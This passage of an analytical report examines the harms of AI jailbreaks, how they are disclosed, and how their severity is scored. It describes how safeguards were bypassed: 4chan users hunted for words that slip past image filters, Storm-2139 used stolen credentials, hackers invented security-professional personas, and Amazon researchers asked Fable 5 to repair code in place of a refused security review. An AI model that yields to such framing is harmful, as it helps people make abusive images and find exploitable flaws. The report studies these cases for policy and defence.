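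After the ban, PiunikaWeb reported that the forum's users were filling up Discord servers and moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. X had changed its terms of service to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026, which Pliny noticed. PiunikaWeb describes what looks like a coordinated effort by the platforms, but its only evidence is the timing. The ban closed a place where at least some members were abusing strangers' photos, but it also made the rest of the group harder for researchers and developers to watch. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 229,000 members were involved with such pictures.

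### The Taylor Swift images

The analysis company Graphika traced the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024 to 4chan, an anonymous internet forum, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. For weeks, users there had held daily competitions to find words and phrases that would get past the filters of image generators, including Microsoft Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E, to make sexual images of famous women.

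Many image services had banned certain keywords, a safeguard that crowds are good at beating. The company has to think of every word that might lead to a forbidden picture, but once one person finds a word it missed, everyone can use it.

Graphika's analysis found the AI-generated pornographic images of Taylor Swift on 4chan in early January, then on Telegram, and finally on X. One of them stayed on X for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views. X eventually blocked all searches for Swift's name. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* says that the images came from 4chan and from a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes 404 Media's description of the group as dedicated to abusive images of women.

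This is good evidence about the groups but weaker evidence about any particular picture. NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media* reports that other researchers who examined the images were 90% confident that a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, had made them, but did not try to trace where they came from. It is reasonable to infer that the viral image came out of the contest.

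The jailbreak accounts for only part of the harm. It produced the pictures, but X was responsible for leaving one up for 17 hours, and it drew 45 million views. The image would have humiliated Swift far less if only 4chan users had seen it. Cristina López G. of Graphika said Swift wasn't the most frequent target on the 4chan channel. Other targets included Billie Eilish, Ariana Grande and Emma Watson, whose images received much less attention.

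López G. said the 4chan users were motivated by the challenge and saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". Several of the early jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed described similar motives, and both groups shared what worked. But the interviewees mostly targeted the model, while the 4chan users targeted women, so playfulness is poor evidence that a jailbreak community is harmless.

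Microsoft tightened Designer after 404 Media's reporting, within about a week of the images going viral. This was much faster than OpenAI's response to DAN, which took months, but the images had already drawn millions of views. Bloomberg reports that users were still requesting Swift images as of 30 January, including at least one violent one, but doesn't report how many requests succeeded.

Image safeguards did not obviously become much stronger afterwards. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the security firm Mindgard found that a simple prompt that had drawn graphic sexual and violent images from ChatGPT also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. The prompt never explicitly asked for such content. Mindgard's testers were professionals and weren't trying to make pictures of a particular person, but they found the same kind of weakness that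 the 4chan users had been looking for two and a half years earlier.

### Storm-2139

In its case against a network it calls Storm-2139, Microsoft alleges that members sold access to AI services as well as sharing jailbreak methods. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into three groups. Creators wrote tools to get around the safeguards of AI services. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels. Users then made images with them, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities.

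According to Microsoft, the scheme's members collected customers' login credentials that had leaked onto public websites and used them to get into the customers' accounts on services such as Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. It says they altered what the services would do, then resold access with detailed instructions for making prohibited content. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images.

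Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court let it seize a website their network relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal cases. After the seizure, members of the network blamed one another in e-mails to Microsoft's lawyers, and some posted the lawyers' personal details online.

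All of this comes from one side of a civil lawsuit, and the colourful details are the least reliable. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* mentions an offer of access for over $100, and one message to the lawyers describes a service with more than 3,500 users. Both figures come from people trying to direct suspicion at somebody else, one of whom claimed that the original defendants didn't sell anything.

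The role of jailbreaking is also hard to isolate. Microsoft's filters check the request and the finished picture, and by default the system also rewrites prompts to reduce the risk of depicting public figures. The defendants presumably had to get around some of these protections. But customers can adjust their filters within limits, and a few trusted customers have full control. Someone using a stolen key may also have got that customer's settings, in which case the theft itself bypassed some protections that a prompt would otherwise have had to defeat.

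According to the Microsoft complaint, four of the seven people accused only of using the service allegedly made non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. The other three did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, and may have just wanted a good image generator that someone else paid for.

### What hackers do with jailbreaks

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes state-linked hackers who use persona jailbreaks. One group, which Google tracks as UNC2814, was looking for weaknesses in devices such as internet routers. It told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert on software flaws, and invented a scenario to explain its questions. Google also found a persona in PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones. The program sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and a prompt that gives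 the model a harmless role, then taps where Gemini's replies indicate.

These belong to the same family as DAN, but Google doesn't say that the hackers copied them from a forum. They probably didn't need to, since pretending to be a security professional is an obvious idea. Developers can't simply block all such requests, because real security professionals send similar ones every day. Whether the request is acceptable depends on something the chatbot cannot see, as with the consent of the woman in the photo.

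It is also unclear what the personas achieved. Google says that the hackers used them to support research into flaws, but it doesn't report what Gemini would have answered without the invented story. In the same report, Google says that in early 2026 attackers had not achieved breakthrough capabilities to bypass the "core security logic" of frontier models (the most advanced ones) and had turned to tampering with the software around the models. Yet it also lists personas as a way in which attackers steered models past safeguards. These claims can both be true if the first is about a model's strongest protections and the second is about ordinary refusals. Anthropic drew a similar distinction between its classifiers and the refusals that Pliny got past. Google, like Anthropic, has an interest in defining a bypass narrowly.

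Most malicious use doesn't seem to need a jailbreak. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, attackers mostly use chatbots as other people do, for research and technical problems. In November 2025 Google wrote that some attackers were moving beyond this, and gave the example of PROMPTFLUX, malware that uses Gemini to rewrite its own code. The group's February 2026 edition reports productivity gains in researching targets, manipulating people and writing malware. Saving an hour on an e-mail helps a criminal, and a chatbot will often write the e-mail because the request doesn't show what it is for.

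In the most serious incident in the May report, criminals planned to exploit a flaw in a popular administration tool on a mass scale before the tool's maker knew about it. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second login step. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped the criminals find and exploit it, because their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google worked with the affected company to fix the flaw, and thinks this may have prevented the attack. It doesn't believe the model was Gemini, and gives no evidence that anyone had to jailbreak whichever model was used, so the incident shouldn't be counted as harm from a shared jailbreak.

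Hackers do use tools that strangers have put online, which in Google's account are mainly programs for getting and managing accounts. A group linked to China tried to use a public script that signs up for premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Another used public tools that let several people share a pool of accounts on Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's services. Pooling hides each person's activity among the others' and makes a ban less disruptive. It also gives an attacker more chances to find a request that works, though it doesn't change what the model refuses. Some hackers also experimented with a public add-on for Claude containing a digest of more than 85,000 old security flaws, which is more like a textbook than a jailbreak.

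Criminals also sell access to chatbots. Google describes an "underground jailbreak ecosystem" in which services such as Xanthorox advertise themselves as independent. The phrase "jailbreak ecosystem" suggests that at least some of them run on other companies' models with the safeguards bypassed. Shen and colleagues had already noticed forum-style jailbreaks in underground services in 2023. Buyers don't have to know what a jailbreak is, and sellers have a reason to keep finding new ones as developers block the old ones.

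The May report doesn't state how often attackers' jailbreaks failed, and such a figure would be easy to misread. Gasmi and colleagues found that altered forum prompts succeeded only 2.0% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 64% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had stopped 98% of attempts even though most attackers who kept trying eventually got an answer.

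### Would it have happened anyway?

One defence of publishing jailbreaks is that the people who misuse them could have got the same result elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safety training, and some have little to begin with. Dolly answered most of Shen's forbidden questions without a jailbreak, and Dolphin's makers trained it not to refuse. On this argument, a jailbreak does harm only through the capability it adds, so one that gets ChatGPT to write a scam e-mail does no extra harm if an open-weight model would have written the same e-mail.

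The argument is strong when the output is information and the person seeking it is determined. Anthropic applied it to Amazon's report on Fable 5 after finding that less capable models could identify the same software flaws.

| Case | Easiest substitute | What the jailbreak probably added |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit bikini pictures | another chatbot, or a plainer request | little, but the forum added a willing helper |
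| Swift images | an image generator run on one's own computer | ease, speed and an audience for the results |
| Storm-2139 | the same, or a paid account used within the rules | prohibited images from a high-quality service |
| Hackers' personas | a less colourful request, or a weaker model | unknown, perhaps some saved time |

The second column is less reassuring for images of real people than for published recipes. Adding a recipe to an eleventh library does little extra damage, but a fake sexual image of a woman who has never been in one is a new injury to her, however many similar images of other people exist. Bloomberg notes that celebrity deepfakes had been available online for years before the Swift images, and that cases involving ordinary people were rising as the tools became easier to use. We would expect this pattern if how easy the images are to make matters more than whether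 they can be made at all.

The argument that jailbreaks add little harm because substitutes exist only works if nearly everybody who would use the jailbreak would also go to the trouble of using the substitute. Suppose 1,000 people would like a fake sexual image of somebody they know. If a free chatbot will make it in a minute, perhaps 300 of them do it. If they have to install an open-weight image generator and learn to use it, perhaps 30 do. The easier route would then produce 270 more victims. These numbers are invented, and the real drop could be much smaller, since many websites now handle the installation for the user.

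People's behaviour gives some evidence about whether the substitutes are as good. The Storm-2139 members allegedly stole credentials and built special software to reach a commercial service, though free image generators were available. Google's hackers went to considerable trouble to get premium accounts, so they evidently thought the commercial models were worth it. However, an attacker may also want a commercial service because somebody else pays for the computers, which seems a likely motive for the three users who made nothing prohibited. The 4chan users' behaviour is even weaker evidence, because a generator without a filter would have spoiled their game.

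The argument also has an odd consequence when several developers rely on it at once. Mindgard's prompt worked on both ChatGPT and Grok. OpenAI could say that fixing ChatGPT would achieve nothing because people would move to Grok, and SpaceXAI could say the same about fixing Grok. Each would be right if the other did nothing, but if both fixed the problem, the easy source would disappear. If each system's capability gain is measured against all the others, none will appear to do harm, even when together they do a lot. Open-weight models weaken this objection, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, but it still matters for everyone who would not download one.

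### Stronger models

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the gap between the guarded model and the best alternative, and on how much the jailbreak damages the answers. If the guarded model scores F on some dangerous task, the jailbreak costs it a share t of that score, and the best freely available model scores W, the gain is

F × (1 − t) − W

Zhu and colleagues tested several jailbroken Claude models and found that the weakest lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. If an older guarded model scores 60 and a freely available one scores 45, the larger loss brings the jailbroken model down to about 40, so an attacker would do better with the freely available one. If both models then improve by 20 points, to 80 and 65, and the smaller loss applies, the jailbroken model scores about 74. The jailbreak now gives the attacker a gain of about 9 points, even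 though the gap between the two models before jailbreaking is still 15 points.

Only the two losses in this example are measurements, and they come from multiple-choice tests. On a longer task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost around 40%, which would put the jailbroken model at 48, worse than the free one again. So the result depends on whether jailbroken models stay good at long tasks as well as exam questions. It also depends on W. If open-weight models catch up, the gain shrinks however well the jailbreak works, and a prompt that gave criminals a real advantage when it appeared might give them none a year later.

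Old reassurances about the harm from shared jailbreaks have become unreliable. A forum member who posted a drug recipe from ChatGPT in 2023 could fairly say that a search engine would have done as well. Someone posting a working exploit from a 2026 model would have to check what a search engine or an open-weight model can do now before saying the same, and the answer could differ for software flaws, biology and fraud.

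The formula also leaves out scale and price. A jailbroken chatbot may write scam messages no better than a weaker model's and still cause more harm than a better model that only a few people can run, because it writes them for thousands of people through a website they already use. For images of real people, quality beyond a certain point hardly matters. A picture that fools a victim's colleagues already harms her, and one made with the tools of January 2024 drew more than 45 million views.

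### What nobody can count

Known cases usually came to light because the victim was famous or a journalist was watching. Swift's images became news within days. The woman in the sari may never have learned that strangers had altered her photo, and nothing would connect her to a jailbreak forum if WIRED had not found the thread. Graphika's remark that anyone can be a target, "from global celebrities to school children", includes people like her, who rarely appear in reports.

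Reddit deleted the request and the picture and banned the forum. Microsoft kept the images and prompts out of its court filings so that they wouldn't circulate further. Both were right to do so, but as a result outsiders can't check how many pictures there were or which prompts made them.

Harm from private use is even harder to measure. Grosse and Ebert's British survey does not show what people who tried to get past a refusal did with the answers. A developer could search its logs, but it would see only the requests, not their consequences, and would miss requests that looked innocent. People who run open-weight models at home leave no logs with any company. Counting them would also help test the counterfactual argument, since they took the substitute.

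It is equally hard to count the harm prevented when a jailbreak becomes public and the developer blocks it. The number of blocked requests is a poor measure, because one user may try a blocked prompt twenty times, while a hundred others hear that it has stopped working and don't try it at all. Some of those who gave up will have gone to another chatbot.

Whether publishing a jailbreak does more harm than keeping it secret depends on unknown numbers, such as how often people would misuse it and how soon the developer would block it. Suppose a jailbreak is public for ten days before the developer blocks it, and people misuse it 1,000 times a day, for a total of 10,000 misuses. If the finder had instead shared it with a closed group of 20 people who each misused it five times a day, and the developer took a year to notice, the total would be 36,500. If each person misused it only once a day,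 the total would be 7,300, and publication would have done more harm. For Microsoft's Designer, the public record includes the date of the fix and the number of views of one picture, but not how many images people made before the fix or would have gone on to make without it.

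## Who should be told, and who decides how serious it is

Someone who finds a working jailbreak can post it, report it to the developer or keep it private. People who find flaws in ordinary software have faced the same choice for decades. Many now practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer first and publishing only after it has had time to respond. Members of jailbreak forums mostly post what they find immediately.

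### Posting at once or waiting

In software, the finder reports the flaw privately and agrees with the developer on a publication date, often about 90 days away. The developer writes a fix in the meantime, so most attackers learn of the flaw only when it is already being fixed. The deadline exists because a company might otherwise never act on the report. Publication prompts customers to install the fix and lets other researchers learn from the mistake. Anthropic notes that security researchers have long believed such reports help defenders more than attackers.

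This argument carries over best to jailbreaks that give real help with something dangerous, because anyone can use a posted prompt until the developer patches the chatbot. That can take a long time, as it did with DAN.

There are good reasons to post a jailbreak publicly at once. Developers read the forums, so a public post reaches them as fast as a private report, and it reaches all of them. Other users can test the claim, which they can't do with a private report. Publicity may also speed up the fix, as it apparently did when Microsoft tightened Designer after the Taylor Swift images. And most of what people post is trivial, such as a way to make a chatbot swear, and doesn't justify waiting 90 days to publish.

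Someone who finds a jailbreak often doesn't know whether it is trivial enough to post or dangerous enough that they should report it instead. If they get a chatbot to answer a question about lockpicking that it had refused, they have not learned whether the same prompt would also get it to write malware. To find out, they would have to ask for malware, which breaks the developer's rules and could get their account closed. They could describe the technique in general terms and withhold the prompt, but if the technique is simple, the description may be all that another user needs.

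### Why software practice fits imperfectly

A software flaw is usually a mistake in a specific piece of code, and a correct fix removes it, whereas a jailbreak exploits a tendency spread through the whole model. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports a mathematical argument for a similar conclusion. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

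Resilient Cyber explains the result by arguing that finite rules can't cover the infinitely many ways to phrase a request. But a finite rule such as "refuse everything" can cover infinitely many cases, so the claim must be about filters that also let useful requests through. Even then, a proof that some bypass exists doesn't show how long it takes to find, and developers have raised that time a lot for some subjects. A jailbreak report can therefore still lead to a worthwhile fix, even if it isn't a final one.

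Fixing a jailbreak may also make the chatbot less useful to other users. Software patches sometimes break things, but a patch against a jailbreak nearly always works by refusing more requests, and some of those will be harmless.

Disclosure is also harder when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, affected a huge range of products because they all contained the same free logging component, Log4j. Its maintainers could fix the component once, and everybody else could install the new version. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models has no shared component to repair. The finder has to contact all five, each has to train its own defence, and publication isn't safe until the slowest has finished. Telling more companies also raises the risk of a leak. If each of the five has a 10% chance of leaking the jailbreak before the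 last fix is ready, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

Fixes are easier to distribute for chatbots that run on the developer's own servers than for most software. The developer can update the model for everyone at once, whereas a software company has to wait for millions of customers to install a patch. Distribution is harder for open-weight models, where delaying disclosure protects only people who will download a later version.

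### The technique that Pliny kept back

In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, who normally publishes his jailbreaks, said he was withholding a technique that worked on all the major models. The only source for this is his own statement. If it is true, it is an example of the hard case just described, in which one person knows of a flaw that several companies would each have to fix.

Coordinated disclosure involves telling the developers about a technique as well as withholding it from the public. Withholding alone keeps the method from people who would misuse it, but the weakness stays open unless the developers learn of it, and someone else may find it independently. Anyone can also claim to have withheld a technique, and such a claim can add to Pliny's reputation without anyone being able to test it.

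He could have the claim checked without publishing the prompt. A trusted third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could run the technique on each model and announce only whether it worked and on which subjects. Without such a check, the statement is weaker evidence than a screenshot, which at least shows a model's answer.

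### Fable 5, 9 June to 1 July 2026

The most consequential jailbreak disclosure so far came from professional researchers at Amazon. Hobbyists were not involved, although Pliny had made his own disputed claim about the same model that week.

| Date, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. It gives Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work |
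| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, with a new classifier |

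Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, described the method in a blog post. According to her account, as relayed in *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked to. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to locate weaknesses.

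It is unclear who was told about the flaw first. According to Kahn, nobody outside the companies knows when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, or why it was testing the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials, and that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Coordinated disclosure normally assumes one finder and one developer, but here competitors, an investor and the White House were all discussing the flaw within a day.

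The order applied to foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

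### Two accounts of the same week

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that found a few minor, already known flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process based on technical facts.

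David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but he had refused. Sacks said the government then issued the order "reluctantly", and according to Tom's Hardware he added that the next move was up to Anthropic. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that a quick fix or pause would have avoided the whole thing.

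The two accounts differ most on how much warning Anthropic got. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard of no national security threat before that. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get the company to withdraw it. Both may be roughly true if officials pressed Anthropic without saying what the threat was. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it couldn't establish the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it.

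Anthropic has the better case on the facts of the jailbreak. In the company's tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and Moussouris agreed with the company. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, arguing that Fable's underlying abilities were not unique. None of this evidence is fully independent, since Anthropic ran the tests and chose Moussouris.

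Anthropic's own account also became more serious. At first the company mentioned only that the model had found known flaws. On 30 June it added the detail most likely to worry an official, that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It stressed that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But its published list of cyber activities puts exploit development in the "high-risk" group that Fable 5 is supposed to block. The code may have been only a test for a repair, which defenders also need.

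The administration's strongest argument was about the model more than the output. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards around it, so a gap found within days raises the question of what else might get through. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, and that the Amazon method worked only within this margin of extra blocking. That is plausible, but in June there was no agreed way to test it.

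Moussouris wrote that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported method almost every time, but it targets only that technique. It also refuses additional harmless requests, which is the drawback she predicted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive.

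### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic then argued that part of the problem was that people had no common way to rate a jailbreak's severity. It drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

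A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with chatbots it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

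Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Adding makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by some factor, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities, and Anthropic does call the scale logarithmic in spirit. But addition alone would let breadth or convenience raise the level of a jailbreak that adds nothing to what an attacker could already do. So a jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

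Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak has revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

In Anthropic's worked example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the Log4Shell flaw. The model does exactly the same thing in all three versions of the example. Two are set in December 2021, when no other tool can find the flaw. The jailbreak then gives an attacker something they could not get elsewhere, in software that runs almost everywhere, so capability gain is high and the other axes count as well. The third version is set today, when every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

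This is a good way to measure the harm done by one jailbreak, but the rating depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score 0 for capability gain and be rated informational. A reviewer who doubted those tests, or who asked what the same method might find in unfamiliar code, could rate it differently. The baseline also rises with every release, so jailbreaks of five successive models could each be rated minor even though the fifth jailbreak was far more dangerous than the first.

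### Two other scales

The think tank CNAS published its own four axes for judging how serious a jailbreak is on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It gives no points or formula. Three of the axes, universality, unlocks and diffusion, correspond fairly closely to Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. CNAS also distinguishes between openly publishing a technique and openly publishing a prompt, which is useful for judging forums, where people usually post the finished prompt.

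The two scales differ on their fourth axis. CNAS's is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation, or long tasks that the model carries out itself. Anthropic's is how much work is left for the attacker. The two are related, since a jailbreak that lasts through a long task leaves less to do by hand, but a prompt could be very easy to use and still fail after one answer. CNAS's scale also covers every subject, while Anthropic's covers only cyberattacks.

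CNAS cares more than Anthropic about who applies the scale. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models, judge their severity and authorise publication. The official response would depend on the severity, ranging from a patch to withdrawing the model. This process would have helped in June, when the government seems to have acted on a report that it had not yet tested against other models. It fits hobbyists less well, because a forum user has usually published a jailbreak before any agency hears of it, and CNAS does not explain what authorisation would mean for that person.

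0DIN, the firm that buys jailbreak reports, uses a different formula again, described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of companies, out of at most five, whose models the jailbreak works on, and BM is the share of models. The other two terms cover how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that worked on every model and every subject but produced harmless answers would score 7 out of 10. One that worked on only one of ten tested models, covered a fifth of the subjects and produced the most dangerous answers possible would score 4.25. Anthropic's rule would reverse that order, since it would rate the first jailbreak CJS-0.

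The scales probably differ because they have different purposes. 0DIN needs to decide which reports are worth paying for, and a technique that breaks everyone's models is interesting to sell and to study. Anthropic needs to decide how fast to react. If Pliny's withheld technique works as he says, it would earn 4 points from 0DIN before anyone had looked at the models' answers. Anthropic's scale doesn't include the number of companies affected.

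### How a forum jailbreak would score

DAN is the obvious test case, and CNAS uses it as an example of a universal jailbreak. The scores below are estimates for DAN in early 2023, treating Anthropic's scale as if it covered all subjects.

| Anthropic's axis | Closest CNAS axis | DAN on ChatGPT, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Unlocks | Zero or close to it. A search engine would have done about as well |
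| Breadth | Universality | High. The same text worked with questions on many subjects |
| Ease of weaponization | None | High as far as the prompt goes, since users only had to paste it |
| Discoverability | Diffusion | As high as possible. It was on Reddit |
| None | Depth | Low to middling. It worked in conversation, and the chatbot could not act on its own |

DAN would therefore score high on three of Anthropic's axes and still be rated CJS-0. Yet *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. This nearly describes DAN, so the difference between the lowest and highest ratings comes from the strength of the underlying model.

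Forums raise two of the four scores almost automatically, because members improve a prompt until a stranger can paste it, and then they post it where everyone can find it. Breadth tends to rise too, because users prefer prompts that work for whatever they want to ask. The severity of a popular forum jailbreak therefore depends mainly on capability gain, which is also the score that forum members are least able to judge.

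A typical forum jailbreak of 2026 would probably still score low. It stops the model from refusing, but separate classifiers still block the most dangerous cyber requests, and most of what the model will then provide is available elsewhere. The exception would be a prompt that also got past the classifiers. Posting it would immediately raise its discoverability score to the maximum, and so increase its severity, while a confidential report to a trusted party would score 0 for discoverability.

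None of these scales would be much use for measuring the harm that jailbreak forums have most clearly done, which is helping people make sexual images of real people. Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks. On CNAS's broader scale, a prompt for making such images might score low for unlocks, because other tools can produce similar ones.

### Who should keep the score

Resilient Cyber objects that a severity scale run by the companies whose models it rates will face the same doubts as software vendors' ratings of their own flaws. The June dispute shows how easily such doubts arise. Anthropic may well be right that the Amazon jailbreak was minor, but it had lost its newest product and badly wanted it back. Choosing an outside judge, Moussouris, didn't settle the matter either. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" and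 that hiring her may have made relations worse.

The newsletter favors giving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is drafting a scoring system for AI flaws in general. Its writer, as he admits, is a founding member of the scoring project, along with people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. That group is broader than Anthropic's partners but hardly independent of the AI companies.

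His more useful warning is about how organisations use scores. Software flaws have had a common severity score from 0 to 10, called CVSS, for nearly two decades. He cites research finding that fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random, because the score ignores whether anyone is attacking the flaw. A US agency has since dropped CVSS as the basis for federal deadlines. Jailbreak scores could go wrong in the same way. A prompt that works on both a shop's help bot and a model with access to a company's servers would get one score because it is one technique, but the possible damage is very different.

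Anthropic's scale partly accounts for this through capability gain and through the reviewers' freedom to raise a level. But a government that distrusts a developer could use that freedom to raise the level of almost anything.

### The rules hobbyists face

The terms hobbyists accept when they open an account affect them more than companies' severity scales and official procedures do. A developer can ban an account that breaks its rules. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned over malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but those belonged to suspected attackers, so the figure doesn't show how many hobbyists lost accounts. With Fable 5, Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so someone trying prompts for fun leaves a record.

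Platforms where people share jailbreaks have imposed restrictions of their own. Reddit banned the largest jailbreak forum in December 2025. The same month, users noticed new terms for X, due to take effect on 15 January 2026. According to PiunikaWeb, they forbid jailbreaking, prompt engineering and prompt injection intended to override safety controls, and users who break the rule could lose their accounts. The terms also let X train Grok, its built-in chatbot, on users' prompts, so X could learn from a jailbreak and close the account of the person who wrote it.

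It isn't clear from that report whether the rule covers someone who posts a prompt for another company's chatbot. Pliny was still announcing jailbreaks on X in June 2026, five months after the rule took effect, so X was evidently not applying it to every such post. When a platform enforces a rule inconsistently, hobbyists have little idea of what is safe to post, and the platform chooses whom to punish.

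Bans also hurt some people more than others. The hackers Google described had pooled accounts and used scripts to replace them, so losing one hardly mattered. A student or academic who tests models under their own name has one account and possibly a career that depends on it. The rule is therefore likely to discourage the careful people first.

This is the main argument for a legal safe harbour, a promise that companies will not sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. Shayne Longpre and colleagues set out the best-known version in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), where they asked for protection from both legal action and account closure. Protection from account closure matters more to most hobbyists, since companies can close an account much more easily than they can go to court.

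Companies already offer something similar for conventional flaws. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic welcomes reports from security researchers who act in good faith. It authorises jailbreak testing by people it has accepted into its HackerOne programmes, who must agree to its secrecy terms. Anthropic's June 2026 commitments to the US government did not cover protection for other outside testers. In 2026 a hobbyist's protection still depended mostly on joining a company's programme, and X's new terms gave hobbyists less protection.

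Conditions on a wider safe harbour can deal with most of the objection that anyone caught misusing a chatbot could claim to have been testing it. A company might protect only people who stop once they have shown the weakness, avoid real victims and report what they found. The 4chan users who made pictures of Taylor Swift would not qualify, because she was a real victim.

Reporting is the harder condition, because it determines whether the forums are covered. If protection requires coordinated disclosure, it will exclude nearly everyone who posts publicly before reporting, including the people who built DAN. If it doesn't, a company would have to promise not to ban someone who has just posted a working jailbreak to 200,000 strangers. A compromise would be to protect immediate publication when the finder has shown only trivial results, and require a private report for anything that touches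 weapons, cyberattacks or pictures of real people. Hobbyists would often misjudge which rule applied, but they can at least recognise a subject, whereas judging how much a jailbreak adds to someone's capabilities usually takes an expert.
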